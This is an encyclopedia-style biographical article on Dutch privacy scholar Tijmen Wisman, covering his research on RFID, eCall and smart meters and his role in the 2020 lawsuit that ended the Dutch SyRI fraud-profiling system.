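# Tijmen Wisman: Dutch privacy law scholar and chair of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten

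## Legal training, university post and first research, to 2013

Tijmen Wisman is a Dutch legal scholar who works on privacy, data protection and state surveillance. Wisman is an assistant professor at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and has chaired Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (the Platform), a Dutch civil-rights foundation. The Platform helped bring the lawsuit that ended SyRI, a government system for flagging people as possible fraud risks. The case was largely about what a state may do with data that people provided for another purpose, a question Wisman had been writing about since at least 2013.

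### Education and posts

VU Amsterdam's staff profile lists him as *mr. Tijmen Wisman*. The Dutch title *mr.*, short for *meester in de rechten*, marks a university law degree. Neither the profile nor his short biography from CPDP, a yearly conference on computers, privacy and data protection, gives the university or year of the degree.

Wisman's earliest recorded job was with RFID Platform the Netherlands, for which his profile again lists no dates or duties. RFID (radio-frequency identification) uses small tags, each with an antenna and a chip holding a unique number, which a reader picks up by radio over a short distance. Shops use the tags to track stock, and travel cards and office passes work similarly. A study of RFID by ETAG, a European technology assessment group, lists the lawyer Bart Schermer as the platform's chairman. In an article on surveillance, van der Velden and Ponte cite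 the platform for the expectation that RFID would make many processes safer and more effective, so it was probably not campaigning against the technology.

Schermer also wrote ECP.NL's *Verkenning mogelijkheden uniform logo-systeem voor rfid-toepassingen*, a 2009 report for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs on whether products with RFID tags should carry a logo. According to the report, RFID's main selling point is that a reader can collect information easily and from a distance. This also creates the privacy problem, because the reader can collect personal data without the person noticing. A logo would at least tell people that a tag was there, but little more.

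Wisman's first traceable publication is *The Privacy Coach* (Broenink, Hoepman and colleagues, 2010), which describes a phone application that reads an RFID tag and tells the user whether to accept it. The user first answers a questionnaire about privacy preferences, and the answers stay on the phone. When the user holds the phone against a card or product, the phone reads the tag's number, sends only that number to a server and gets back the company's privacy policy. The phone then compares the policy with the user's preferences item by item and reports "no match" if any item is unacceptable. The paper lists its six authors alphabetically, with Wisman last, and describes him as an independent consultant. It does not specify what each author contributed.

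The system was a limited demonstration. Phones at the time could not read standard product tags, which used a different radio frequency, so the team used another kind of tag. A user who got "no match" could only refuse the tag or accept the policy. Broenink and colleagues acknowledged that it would have been better if people could negotiate. The design still depended on people being able to refuse, and Wisman's later research concerns devices for which they cannot.

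Wisman began a doctorate at VU Amsterdam in 2010. According to the university's record, it awarded the degree on 23 January 2019 for the thesis *The Quest for the Effective Protection of the Right to Privacy*, with Arno Lodder and Andrew Murray as supervisors and M. van der Linden as co-supervisor. The profile still describes Wisman as finishing the doctorate, and VU Amsterdam repeats this outdated text on its research portal under the title "dr." A few paragraphs further down, the profile lists the thesis as defended.

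Wisman teaches privacy and data protection, internet governance, and a course on international business and internet law, according to the profile, which is consistent with the CPDP biography. Wisman also coordinates dissertations for a master's programme in internet law and intellectual property. VU Amsterdam's entry for the *European Data Protection Law Review* lists Wisman as the journal's case law editor from 2015 to 2020. None of the university's pages gives a date for Wisman's appointment as assistant professor.

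### The legal tests

Most of what Wisman has written or argued in court comes back to a few provisions of European law.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) protects private life, home and correspondence, and binds the Netherlands and the other states that have signed the Convention. Its second paragraph sets the limits of the right. A court first asks whether the state has interfered with private life. Storing data can count as interference. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state interferes with private life by keeping someone's DNA profile, even if nobody looks at it.

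The state has to justify any interference. The measure needs a basis in law, and that law must be foreseeable, meaning that people can tell from it when and how the authorities may act. Britain lost *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) on this requirement because its rules on police telephone tapping were too obscure for anyone to know what they allowed. The measure must also serve one of the aims listed in Article 8, such as national security, the prevention of crime or the economic well-being of the country. States seldom fail this requirement because the list is broad. Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate, going no further than the aim justifies. In *Marper*, the British government had a legitimate aim, fighting crime, but lost because it kept the DNA and fingerprints of people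 whom no court had convicted, with no time limit.

The EU Charter protects similar rights against interference by EU institutions, and by member states when they apply EU law. Its Article 7 closely follows Article 8 ECHR. Its Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data, including a rule that organisations must process data fairly and for specified purposes. Any limit on either right must be based in law, preserve the essence of the right and be proportionate.

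The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which was in force when Wisman began publishing, had the same rule. Connected devices make the rule harder to uphold because, as PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation* guidance points out, third parties may process the data for purposes the person never agreed to and may not know about.

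The rule also has an exception: a legislature may pass a statute authorising a new use of data already collected, as long as the statute is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an interest such as public security. So when the state wants to reuse data, the purpose rule often settles little on its own, and the argument returns to foreseeability and proportionality.

### "Purpose and function creep by design"

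In *Purpose and function creep by design*, Wisman (2013) applied these concerns to the Internet of Things, in which everyday objects collect and exchange data over a network without direct human action. The article, published in the *European Journal of Law and Technology* while Wisman was a doctoral student, examines whether EU policy on the Internet of Things amounts to creep "by design" that conflicts with Article 8 ECHR.

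The Internet of Things grew out of RFID. Kevin Ashton introduced the term in 1999 in a presentation for Procter & Gamble, which wanted to keep track of its lipsticks. Tags on the lipsticks and readers in the shelves reported the stock to a database, and the tag came off at the till. Wisman asks what becomes possible if the tag stays on. The European Commission was already considering household uses, such as clothes that signal to a washing machine which programme to run, and expected 50 billion connected things by 2020.

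Purpose creep is the use of data for a goal other than the one for which they were collected, while function creep is the use of a technology for a job it was not originally meant to do. Wisman credits the distinction to Lodder, who objected to a loose use of "function creep" and proposed the term "purpose creep". One of the article's examples is an EU-funded project to monitor patients with heart implants remotely, which received about €2.5 million from the Commission. If an outsider used the heart data for something unrelated to care, that would be purpose creep, whereas using the implant itself for another end would be function creep, which Wisman considers worse. The example has some basis in a 2006 report for the EU, which suggested that implants might "make our society more secure" by helping police and intelligence agencies to take preventive measures. The distinction also matters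 legally, because a rule about the purposes of data does little to restrain a person who uses a device to switch something off.

Wisman's argument starts with the EU's research programme for 2007 to 2013, which had a budget of €53.2 billion, including €9.1 billion for information and communication technology. These figures come from official documents. Wisman compares the programme's ten themes with the fields in which an EU research group expected the Internet of Things to spread, and finds that they almost coincide. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because headings like health, energy, transport and food would overlap with nearly any technology of general use. Wisman estimates direct funding for the Internet of Things at only about €70 million, little more than a thousandth of the whole budget, based on correspondence with an EU representative. Indirect funding might run to hundreds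 of millions, but Wisman concedes that nobody can say exactly what counts towards it.

Wisman then turns to security research, for which the same programme reserved €1.4 billion. In 2004 the Commission had convened a "Group of Personalities" to advise on it. Many of the 27 members came from defence and security companies, including Thales, BAE Systems and EADS. The group recommended more public money for security research, and the Commission's policy paper that year reused some of its wording. One project that followed, INDECT, worked on software to recognise dangerous or criminal behaviour in video footage and on a system for gathering intelligence from websites and social networks. All of this is documented, but the article does not show a link between INDECT and household devices. Wisman acknowledges that the security projects do not directly relate to the Internet of Things, and asks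 the reader to imagine the effect if data from one were fed into the other.

A 2007 concept paper from the Future Group, an informal circle of interior ministers and experts who advised on European home affairs policy, is better evidence than the coincidence between the two lists. It predicted that almost everything a person used, bought or visited would leave a detailed digital record, and welcomed the "huge opportunities for more effective and productive public security efforts". The paper shows that people close to EU policy wanted the data for policing, but not that the Commission funded connected devices for that reason.

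Wisman could point to an existing law, the Data Retention Directive of 2006, which obliged telecommunications providers to keep traffic and location data, but not the content of messages, so that the authorities could use them against serious crime. Wisman argued that as household devices went online, their signals would be retained too, and the police could use data from a consumer service from the moment they existed. This described the law accurately for conventional telephone and internet traffic, but its extension to household devices was Wisman's interpretation. The main support for it, the Commission's recommendation on smart meters, does not mention data retention. In April 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU declared the directive invalid as a disproportionate interference with Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter. The ruling supported Wisman's doubts about blanket retention, but it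 also removed the law on which this part of the forecast relied.

The article's most original claim is that authorities able to operate people's devices could control them remotely as well as watch them. Wisman borrows his terms from Schermer, the former RFID Platform chairman, who wrote of a shift from an "architecture of observation" to an "architecture of control". Some of the evidence is factual. The Commission's specifications for smart meters included remote disconnection of the electricity supply, and the hacker Jay Radcliffe showed that insulin pumps would accept commands from outside, up to a fatal dose. But Wisman is speculating when he suggests that eCall, the emergency call system for cars, could gain a function for stopping the vehicle, or that intelligence agencies might find the pumps useful. The article contains no case of a European authority using a household device against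 its owner, and the grid or metering operator, not the police, controls the switch on a smart meter. In 2013 the shift of power from citizen to state was therefore still a forecast, though a reasonable one, because once every home has devices that can be controlled remotely, a new law or a compliant company is enough for the state to start using them.

A few details are too poorly sourced to support Wisman's argument. For example, he cites a single web link for his claim that every mobile phone has a backdoor through which the police can switch on the microphone, even when the phone is off.

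The Commission's answer to all this was data protection, which Wisman thinks is the wrong answer. Its 2009 action plan discussed privacy under the heading of lifting obstacles to the uptake of the Internet of Things. Wisman objects that even when data is secure, accurate and lawfully held, the person can still have lost something, because a record now exists of what happened at home. People who know that their surroundings register them will behave more cautiously, which makes them less free. Others may make decisions about them using data they cannot see, which reduces their autonomy. Wisman calls rules that improve how data is handled while its collection grows "data dispossession". Lokke Moerel, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum about a paper with Corien Prins, also concluded that the Internet of Things was undermining EU data protection law, though that paper dealt with the private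 sector, whereas Wisman mainly criticises public policy.

The hardest question about the article is how strongly to read the phrase "by design". The phrase ordinarily implies a plan, but Wisman does not allege one. In the conclusion he calls the area grey and accepts that explicit intent is missing, but holds that the effect can arise anyway. On that reading, the creep results from the architecture. If devices record everything and their data is easy to exchange, new uses will follow whether or not anyone planned them. *If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017), an essay from the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, described something close to this as "inverted function creep", in which companies design systems from the start for the widest possible use. The claim that creep can arise without intent is much easier to defend than the claim that it is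 planned, but the article's rhetoric, with its "grotesque project" and its citizen tied down by digital strings, often suggests a plan.

Wisman leaves the legal half of the question largely open. He says that a society in which every act leaves a record the authorities can reach neglects proportionality, but he does not apply the Article 8 test to any specific measure or cite any judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. He also does not discuss the EU Charter, although it bound the Commission directly and the EU was not a party to the Convention. A court could not have done much with the complaint in this form, because foreseeability and proportionality apply to particular rules, and an entire research and industrial policy is too diffuse to measure against them.

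## Doctoral research on smart meters and eCall, 2013 to 2019

Wisman's 2013 article challenged EU technology policy as a whole. The doctorate focused on two devices that EU law was bringing into homes and cars: the smart energy meter and eCall, the system that calls for help after a crash. According to VU Amsterdam, it aimed to assess the foreseeable effects of EU Internet of Things policy on the private sphere of the home and test them against European privacy law. Wisman concentrated on how the European Commission interpreted and enforced the right to privacy while drawing up the rules.

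Wisman defended his thesis, *The Quest for the Effective Protection of the Right to Privacy*, in January 2019. Its subtitle describes a study of how the EU makes policy and rules for "mandatory" Internet of Things systems. The focus on mandatory systems distinguishes the thesis from the earlier research on RFID, since shoppers could refuse a tag but cannot buy a new type of car without eCall.

Wisman stated the finding on smart meters most bluntly in *Reactie consultatie wetsvoorstel energiewet* (2021), a response to a Dutch government consultation. Wisman wrote that the Commission had neither interpreted nor applied the rights to privacy and data protection properly, and had ignored the most important part entirely. Wisman added that commercial motives seemed to have played a large role, but gave no evidence for this there. The conclusion about eCall in a 2016 article is nearly the same.

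### eCall

Regulation 2015/758 made eCall compulsory from 31 March 2018. When sensors detect a crash, a satellite receiver determines the car's position and a built-in mobile phone modem sends a short message to an emergency centre, including the location, direction of travel, number of occupants and vehicle identification number. The modem then opens a voice line between the operator and the people in the car. The Commission expected the system to prevent 2,500 of the EU's 39,000 road deaths a year and to lessen the consequences of 5,850 serious accidents.

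In *eCall and the Quest for Effective Protection of the Right to Privacy*, published in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, Wisman argued that the same equipment could also be used for surveillance. Later in 2016, the traffic law journal *Verkeersrecht* published his Dutch adaptation, *eCall*. In it, he relates that Simon Hania, the privacy and security officer at the navigation company TomTom, asked Commission staff whether they had considered that the police might locate cars by sending them hidden text messages, and that they had not.

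Wisman lists four weaknesses that the Commission could have foreseen, and documents one of them, tracking through phone masts, much better than the rest. If a car's modem registers with a mobile network whenever the engine starts, the network can calculate the car's position from three masts and log its journeys to the minute and to within a hundred metres. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumed that the system would normally be registered. Judith Sargentini, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked Commissioner Neelie Kroes whether cars would be in constant contact with masts. Kroes confirmed that the system would automatically register with the network that had the best coverage. In August 2013 Sargentini asked which parties were involved and whether the car would send them anything that identified it. This time Kroes answered that in normal use the system registered with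 no network and only scanned for available ones. The Commission repeated this on its website and told drivers in the title that they should have no privacy concerns.

Wisman saw this as a change from a system that interfered with every driver's privacy to one that did not. Both versions would save the same lives, so the version that registers could never meet the proportionality test's requirement to use the least intrusive means. Wisman found it incomprehensible that the Regulation does not mention registration, given the Commission's stated ambition to check its proposals against the EU Charter.

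The law is less open on this point than the article suggests, because Article 6 of the Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that the emergency system cannot be traced or constantly tracked. A car that registered at every start would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Still, the Regulation prescribes a result and leaves the design to technical standards.

For the other weaknesses Wisman's *eCall* article shows what might happen, not what anyone had done with eCall:

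- **Location.** The modem can transmit the satellite position, which an insurer could use to refuse cover after a traffic offence, or the authorities to issue speeding fines. Commercial services that share the hardware already planned to use it, for example to find stolen cars.
- **Engine controls.** The security expert Peter Rietveld warned in 2013 that the eCall chip gave access to the engine management system. The Dutch motoring association ANWB also feared that outsiders might switch off cars remotely.
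- **Microphone.** Someone who hacked the system could listen to conversations in the car. The FBI had already asked one maker of car equipment to reprogram its microphones for eavesdropping, and a Dutch bill would give the police hacking powers.

In 2013 Wisman had only speculated that the authorities might use eCall to stop vehicles. By 2016 he could cite a work programme that ENLETS, a European network of police technology chiefs, had published at the end of 2013. It included a built-in means for the police to stop any car on the European market remotely. This shows that police forces wanted the function, but the link to eCall is Wisman's own and depends on Rietveld being right about the engine controls.

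Article 6 contains several safeguards besides the ban on tracking. Emergency centres may use the data only to handle serious accidents and must delete it when it is no longer needed. The car may store only its last three locations. Personal data may not pass between the emergency system and the commercial services in the same car, and manufacturers have to build in technology that protects privacy. Wisman acknowledges that there are many provisions, but objects that they are merely agreements, which work only as long as the party holding the data is trustworthy and no other law requires something different.

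Wisman's example is the Dutch fingerprint database. The Netherlands took fingerprints under an EU regulation meant to prevent travel document fraud, and Dutch legislation then made them available for criminal investigations and national security as well. When the country's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether this was lawful, the Court replied that EU law did not apply. The comparison with eCall is imperfect, because Article 6 expressly limits the use of crash data to emergencies. An EU regulation overrides conflicting national law, so a Dutch statute that gave those data to the police would be open to challenge. But Article 6 mostly restricts the use of data, and it does not clearly prevent police from giving the device a new function by switching on the microphone to record a new conversation.

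Wisman therefore wants the design choices written into the law itself. Under the EU treaties, the legislature may delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the legislature itself must make any choice that is political or allows serious interference with fundamental rights. Wisman thinks whether a car registers with a network is such a choice, yet the Regulation leaves it to the Commission and to standards organisations, which mainly represent business. Anyone who wanted to know what eCall did at start-up had to buy the standard for €61.30. Wisman argues that a standard incorporated into a law must be accessible and foreseeable, like any other law.

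The article proposes two requirements that would fit into a short paragraph, although parliaments are not good at engineering and Wisman concedes that these choices are very complex. The Regulation should have specified that the system only scans for networks. It could also have required the microphone's power supply to stay physically disconnected until a crash occurs or the driver connects it by hand. Neither requirement would prevent an emergency call, so the expected saving of 2,500 lives a year does little to justify leaving them out.

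The forecast that eCall would save 2,500 lives does more to justify making it compulsory. Wisman does not dispute the forecast, but says the Commission never properly weighed it against the disadvantages because it had not noticed them. The impact assessment had twelve lines on personal data and did not mention fundamental rights. It also omitted the option, raised by Europe's privacy regulators, of installing eCall in every car and letting the driver decide whether to activate it. Wisman prefers that option because it respects self-determination, but does not estimate how many of the 2,500 people would die because a driver had left the system off. Without such an estimate, the article shows that the Commission skipped the proportionality test, but does not show that eCall would have failed it.

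The article also predates the first compulsory installations by two years, so it cannot show whether cars now on the road stay off the network, as Kroes promised. It contains no case of anyone using eCall to follow, stop or listen in on a driver.

### What a smart meter reveals

An old electricity meter shows a running total, while a smart meter can record electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and the grid operator can read it remotely. Lodder and Wisman noted in *Artificial intelligence techniques and the smart grid* (2015) that such readings show when people are at home, when they sleep and which appliances they use. Cuijpers and Koops wrote in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (2012) that patterns of use may even indicate religion, because a household that observes Ramadan uses energy at different hours. Shorter intervals reveal more, and Van Aubel, a researcher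 quoted by Radboud University, says that with the consumer's permission a Dutch meter can take a reading every five minutes, and with an added consumption manager every ten seconds.

EU law imposed eCall more directly than smart meters. The Electricity Directive of 2009 required member states to equip at least 80 per cent of consumers with the meters by 2020, but only if an economic assessment was positive. Cuijpers and Koops show that the Dutch government's first bills had assumed that every household must accept a smart meter, although the directive they were based on contained no explicit obligation of that kind. The Senate blocked two bills in 2009 over privacy. After protests by consumer associations, the government gave people a right to refuse the meter, as Knyrim and Trieb (2011) recount in *Smart metering under EU data protection law*. A good part of the compulsion that Wisman objects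 to therefore came from the Dutch government, and the Dutch parliament removed it before Wisman's doctorate was far advanced.

Others also criticised the Commission. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, warned that companies could infer domestic activities from the readings and called for tighter controls, according to ITPro's *EU watchdog flags up smart meter privacy risk*. The Commission relied mainly on a template for assessing the effects on data protection, which Kloza, van Dijk and de Hert (2015) called a missed opportunity in *Assessing the European approach to privacy and data protection in smart grids*. In *A legal challenge to privacy*, Baumgart (2017) doubted whether the obligation to introduce the meters was compatible with Article 7 of the EU Charter.

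The Commission's later record is better. *Responsible and Safe Home Metering* quotes the security and privacy rules in Electricity Directive 2019/944. When the directive was still a proposal, Fratini (2018) pointed out that it contained detailed data protection provisions for smart meters, which would take precedence over the general rules of the GDPR. The proposed provisions came at the end of the period Wisman studied, 2006 to 2017, so they do not refute the finding about how the Commission had acted until then.

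### Sending only totals

Data protection law applies only once data exist. Lodder and Wisman asked the prior question of whether anyone should create the data or make them available at all. They proposed using artificial intelligence to build privacy into the grid, and discussed neural networks and software agents for billing, predicting consumption and negotiating over energy. They did not provide a privacy impact assessment, but believed that a technically sound grid could respect privacy.

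In the 2021 consultation response, Wisman argues more specifically that to balance supply and demand, a grid operator needs to know how much a group of homes uses together, not what each home uses. He cites work published by Microsoft Research in 2011 on adding up readings without revealing them, and recommends homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted figures without decrypting them.

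A simpler method illustrates the principle. Three homes agree on secret numbers that sum to zero. Each adds its number to its reading and sends only the result.

| Home | Use (kWh) | Secret number | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the operator adds the three figures, the secret numbers cancel out, leaving the total of 1.0 kWh. A real system could not use whole numbers, because an operator who knew the secret numbers were whole could still read 0.2 from the decimals of 7.2. It would need new random numbers from a very large range for every reading. It would also need to handle a meter that fails to report, since the remaining secret numbers would no longer sum to zero. Billing needs a separate solution, such as a meter that calculates the amount itself, because a total for the street does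 not show how much each home used.

### The Energy Act

The Dutch government opened a consultation on a new Energy Act in December 2020. It closed in mid-February 2021 with more than 90 responses, according to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. One response, *Reactie consultatie wetsvoorstel energiewet*, has no name or date, but Wisman almost certainly wrote it. Its author describes doctoral research from 2010 to 2017 on how European smart meter policy came about, which matches the subject and starting year of Wisman's doctorate. He probably submitted it on or around 11 February 2021, because its number in the online consultation falls between those of two responses with that date. One is *Zienswijze op “Het wetsvoorstel Energiewet”* (2021) by VEMW, an association of business energy users, and the other is by Energie-Nederland (2021), a trade association of energy companies.

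Wisman thought the bill was on the right track but did not address the design of the meter, which he considered the most important matter. People would have to choose between taking part in the new energy market and keeping their privacy, although encryption made it possible to do both. The explanatory memorandum's section on the consequences for citizens did not mention this. Wisman compared the planned storage of readings to the Data Retention Directive, which the Court of Justice had struck down, and suggested that under Dutch criminal law such detailed measurement might count as systematic observation, for which the police need to meet extra requirements.

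The response also connects the meters to SyRI. The law on which SyRI relied already let public authorities request consumption data from utilities, so meter readings could have ended up in SyRI. They could still reach the Inlichtingenbureau, which supplies municipalities with information about residents. The argument is about legal powers, and Wisman does not claim that SyRI ever processed quarter-hour readings. Because the bill allowed access to meter data wherever another law required it, a limit on use in the Energy Act would not have been enough to keep the readings out of a similar system later.

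The Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology and society, also asked for democratic control and independent supervision of energy data. In November 2021 the ministry reported in its *Consultatieverslag wetsvoorstel Energiewet* that it had considered the responses while revising the bill. The report does not link any change to Wisman's response.

The meters saved less energy than the government had hoped. Netbeheer Nederland's *Net NL special Slimme Meter*, a magazine from the grid operators, cites research that put the savings at about 4 petajoules a year instead of the expected 10. Two thirds of those savings came from the periodic overviews of use and costs that households receive. These overviews do not obviously require a reading every 15 minutes, which helps Wisman's case on proportionality. However, balancing a grid with more solar and wind power is a separate reason for having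 the meters.

The final rules narrowed the right to refuse. From 1 January 2026, every small connection must have a suitable meter, either smart or digital, according to a ministerial report in the Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette. Households can therefore no longer keep an analogue meter, but the mention of digital meters suggests they may still have one that does not send readings. If a household has been offered a suitable meter but has not had one installed, the grid operator must pass personal data about the customer to the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, the inspectorate that enforces the obligation.

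## The Platform and the case against SyRI, 2014 to 2020

A court ended SyRI in February 2020, in a case that Wisman helped to prepare and in which the Platform led the claimants. Wisman later warned that smart meter readings could have ended up in the system.

### The Platform and its chair

The Platform dates from May 2009. According to Privacy First's *Appeal to the Human Rights Board*, the Platform's founders feared that the right to privacy in the Netherlands was becoming "completely illusory", and several civil-society groups later joined them. By 2012 these groups included the Humanist Alliance, the parents' organisation Parents Online, the civil rights association Vrijbit, Privacy First and KDVP, a foundation that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. That year the Platform complained to the head of the new national human rights institute that politicians responded to every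 social problem with more registration, more linking of files and more profiling.

Vincent Böhre signed that letter as chair. Wisman took over between then and February 2020, when the Asser Institute (2020), a research centre for international law in The Hague, interviewed Wisman as the Platform's chair. VU Amsterdam lists Wisman's seat on the Platform's board only from 1 January 2021. Wisman was already chair by then, so the date may mark a new term or the point from which the university recorded the position.

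### How SyRI worked

Dutch authorities had been linking files to find benefit fraud for about ten years before SyRI had its own law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes a 2005 project, Waterproof, which used water consumption to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Wisman's worry about meter readings therefore had a precedent. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the linking into a closed environment they called the "black box".

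Parliament passed the SyRI act in October 2013. It took effect in January 2014, and the government added detailed rules by decree that September. Both chambers had treated the act as a *hamerstuk*, an item that passes without a vote, despite objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. The Council found it difficult to think of any personal data that the rules did not cover.

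A SyRI project went through five steps:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to use SyRI. They had to specify the data and the risk model. The minister announced the start of the project in the government gazette.
2. The bodies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, which replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept a key.
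3. The Inlichtingenbureau ran the coded files against the risk model. Each indicator was worth a number of points, with more for a rarer one, and a score at or above a fixed threshold produced a possible hit.
4. The Inlichtingenbureau decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which people or companies deserved investigation.
5. The minister issued a risk report on each of those and entered it in a register for up to two years. The participating bodies received the reports that they needed for their work, and the police and prosecutors could request them.

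The rules allowed SyRI to use seventeen categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. For health insurance, it could use only the fact that someone was insured. Nearly all these data came from people's other dealings with the state, so SyRI was purpose creep in the sense of Wisman's 2013 article, although it was authorised by statute.

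A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and no authority could impose a penalty based on it alone. People could ask whether they were in the register, but nobody had to tell them that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed. The state also kept the indicators and their scores secret, because people might otherwise adjust their behaviour. Parliament had seen only a few examples, such as a bank balance that grew very fast within a year, or two benefit recipients who lived together but had registered at different addresses.

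After the act took effect, the government started five SyRI projects, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in areas it regarded as problem districts. Gemeente Rotterdam's public notice of one project, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), announced that the data of all households in those two neighbourhoods would go into the system from 25 June 2018.

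### The coalition

The coalition announced its lawsuit on 12 January 2018, in Privacy First's *Coalition launches lawsuit against State over risk profiling*. It included the Platform, Privacy First, KDVP and the NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists. The NJCM's Public Interest Litigation Project had set up the case. Anton Ekker and Douwe Linders of Deikwijs were the lawyers. The novelist Tommy Wieringa joined as a claimant, and the philosopher and columnist Maxim Februari agreed to speak for the campaign. When the summons followed on 27 March, Februari and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a national council of benefit clients, had also become claimants, according to Privacy First's *State sued over risk profiling of citizens*.

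Wisman was not personally a claimant. According to the CPDP biography, Wisman was actively involved in writing the summons and the legal argument throughout the case, but it does not specify which parts. Conference speakers often supply their own biographies, so this is probably Wisman's own description. It is plausible, given Wisman's chairmanship of the Platform and the subject of Wisman's thesis.

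Part of the summons survives in Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten's *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden (concept WGS)* (2018), a response to a later bill on data sharing. The response repeats the summons's list of six things that a law on secret surveillance must make clear, which comes from the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006). They include the conduct that can lead to surveillance, the groups of people it may affect, how long it may last and when the authorities must erase the data. The coalition was asking the court to hold a welfare-fraud system to standards that the European Court had developed for the interception of communications.

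### The campaign

The coalition launched a publicity campaign, *Bij Voorbaat Verdacht* ("suspected in advance"), a week after announcing the lawsuit. A freedom-of-information request produced almost no information about the dozens of SyRI investigations. In 2018, Tweede Kamer members Verhoeven and Buitenweg proposed a motion asking the government to publish SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods and to have the system audited. The risk model was still secret when the court heard the case in October 2019.

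FNV, the largest union in the Netherlands, announced on 17 July 2018 that it was joining the case, as Liberties reported in *Shutdown Risk Profiling System, Groups Tell Dutch Government*. Hendrickx and Wisman (2020) write in *The SyRI Victory* that the union had noticed the case through the campaign and a claimant's appearance on a popular talk show. Both writers took part in the case, Merel Hendrickx as a lawyer at the NJCM's litigation project. They write that FNV's joining gave the lawyers an extra round of argument, which the lawyers used mainly for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and gave the coalition access to people who lived in the neighbourhoods under investigation.

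In Rotterdam, FNV members and volunteers handed out flyers, put up posters and held a neighbourhood meeting. The mayor stopped the city's use of SyRI in July 2019. Hendrickx and Wisman treat this as the campaign's first victory, and the timing supports them. The city council also debated SyRI that month, according to a letter FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021) sent to council members, so the campaign had at least reached local politics.

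Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, heard about the case in February 2019 at a strategy meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which supported the lawsuit. He then sent the court an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. He compared SyRI to fraud inspectors knocking on every door in an area and going through everyone's records. The brief brought the case wide press coverage and made poverty as prominent in the debate as privacy.

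### Wisman's case against SyRI

In the interview with the Asser Institute, Wisman said that "privacy is not the main issue" and that the rule of law and the security of individual citizens mattered more. The SyRI legislation used the words "necessity" and "safeguards" but let the authorities decide which data to collect and analyse those data with secret models, as intelligence agencies do. Wisman knew of no comparable expansion of executive power.

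Wisman argued that SyRI failed the right to privacy's requirements of foreseeability, necessity and proportionality. In his view, it was not foreseeable because its purposes covered three wide policy areas, most of the data categories had no real limits and people could not find out how the state used their data. He based his arguments on necessity and proportionality on the principle that the state needs a reason to process data about a particular person, and may not normally process data about people with no link to an offence. The exceptions typically concerned national security. This was a strict reading of the European case law. Dutch courts had already accepted some linking of files to decide whom to inspect, though with far less data.

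Wisman's most practical objection was that a correct signal from SyRI could lead to the punishment of someone who was unaware of doing anything wrong. Benefit rules are so complicated that even educated people need help with the forms, and the state secretary for social affairs had written that enforcement did not distinguish between intentional and unintentional breaches. A social worker had told Wisman that budget cuts had closed a helpdesk for tax and welfare forms in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods where SyRI was now being used to look for errors. Wisman said "we know for a fact" that most social security "fraud" was unintentional, but cited no figures.

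The alternative was to ask for the right data "at the gate", when people apply, instead of running "a high-tech surveillance system at the exit". Wisman endorsed a suggestion by Carsten Herstel, a director at the ministry, that the government should be notified when a home owner gets rent subsidy. That would also be a data link, but a narrow one with an obvious purpose, and it could prevent some overpayments without a risk score. Checks when people apply would do less about changes they later forget to report, which Wisman mentioned as another common source of error.

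### The judgment

The court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 ECHR. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about whether the state could justify the interference.

The Hague District Court accepted much of the state's case. It held that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and agreed that the state should use new technology for it, a point Çapkurt and Schuurmans include in the opening summary of their case note, *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*. The coalition had not contested the state's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. The court found these figures enough to establish a pressing social need and did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. The coalition had also raised the argument about checks at the gate,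 but the court found too little evidence that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary.

The coalition described SyRI as a dragnet that used data mining and deep learning, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The court could not verify the state's description because the state had not shown it the risk model or the indicators. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, the court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed both. It rejected the claim that SyRI could collect data at random, because the list of data categories, though long, was closed.

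The state lost on proportionality for two main reasons, one of which was secrecy. Nobody outside the system could check whether the indicators were valid or how the model reached its result, and the court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. People whom SyRI had cleared also could not check whether the state had been right to process their data.

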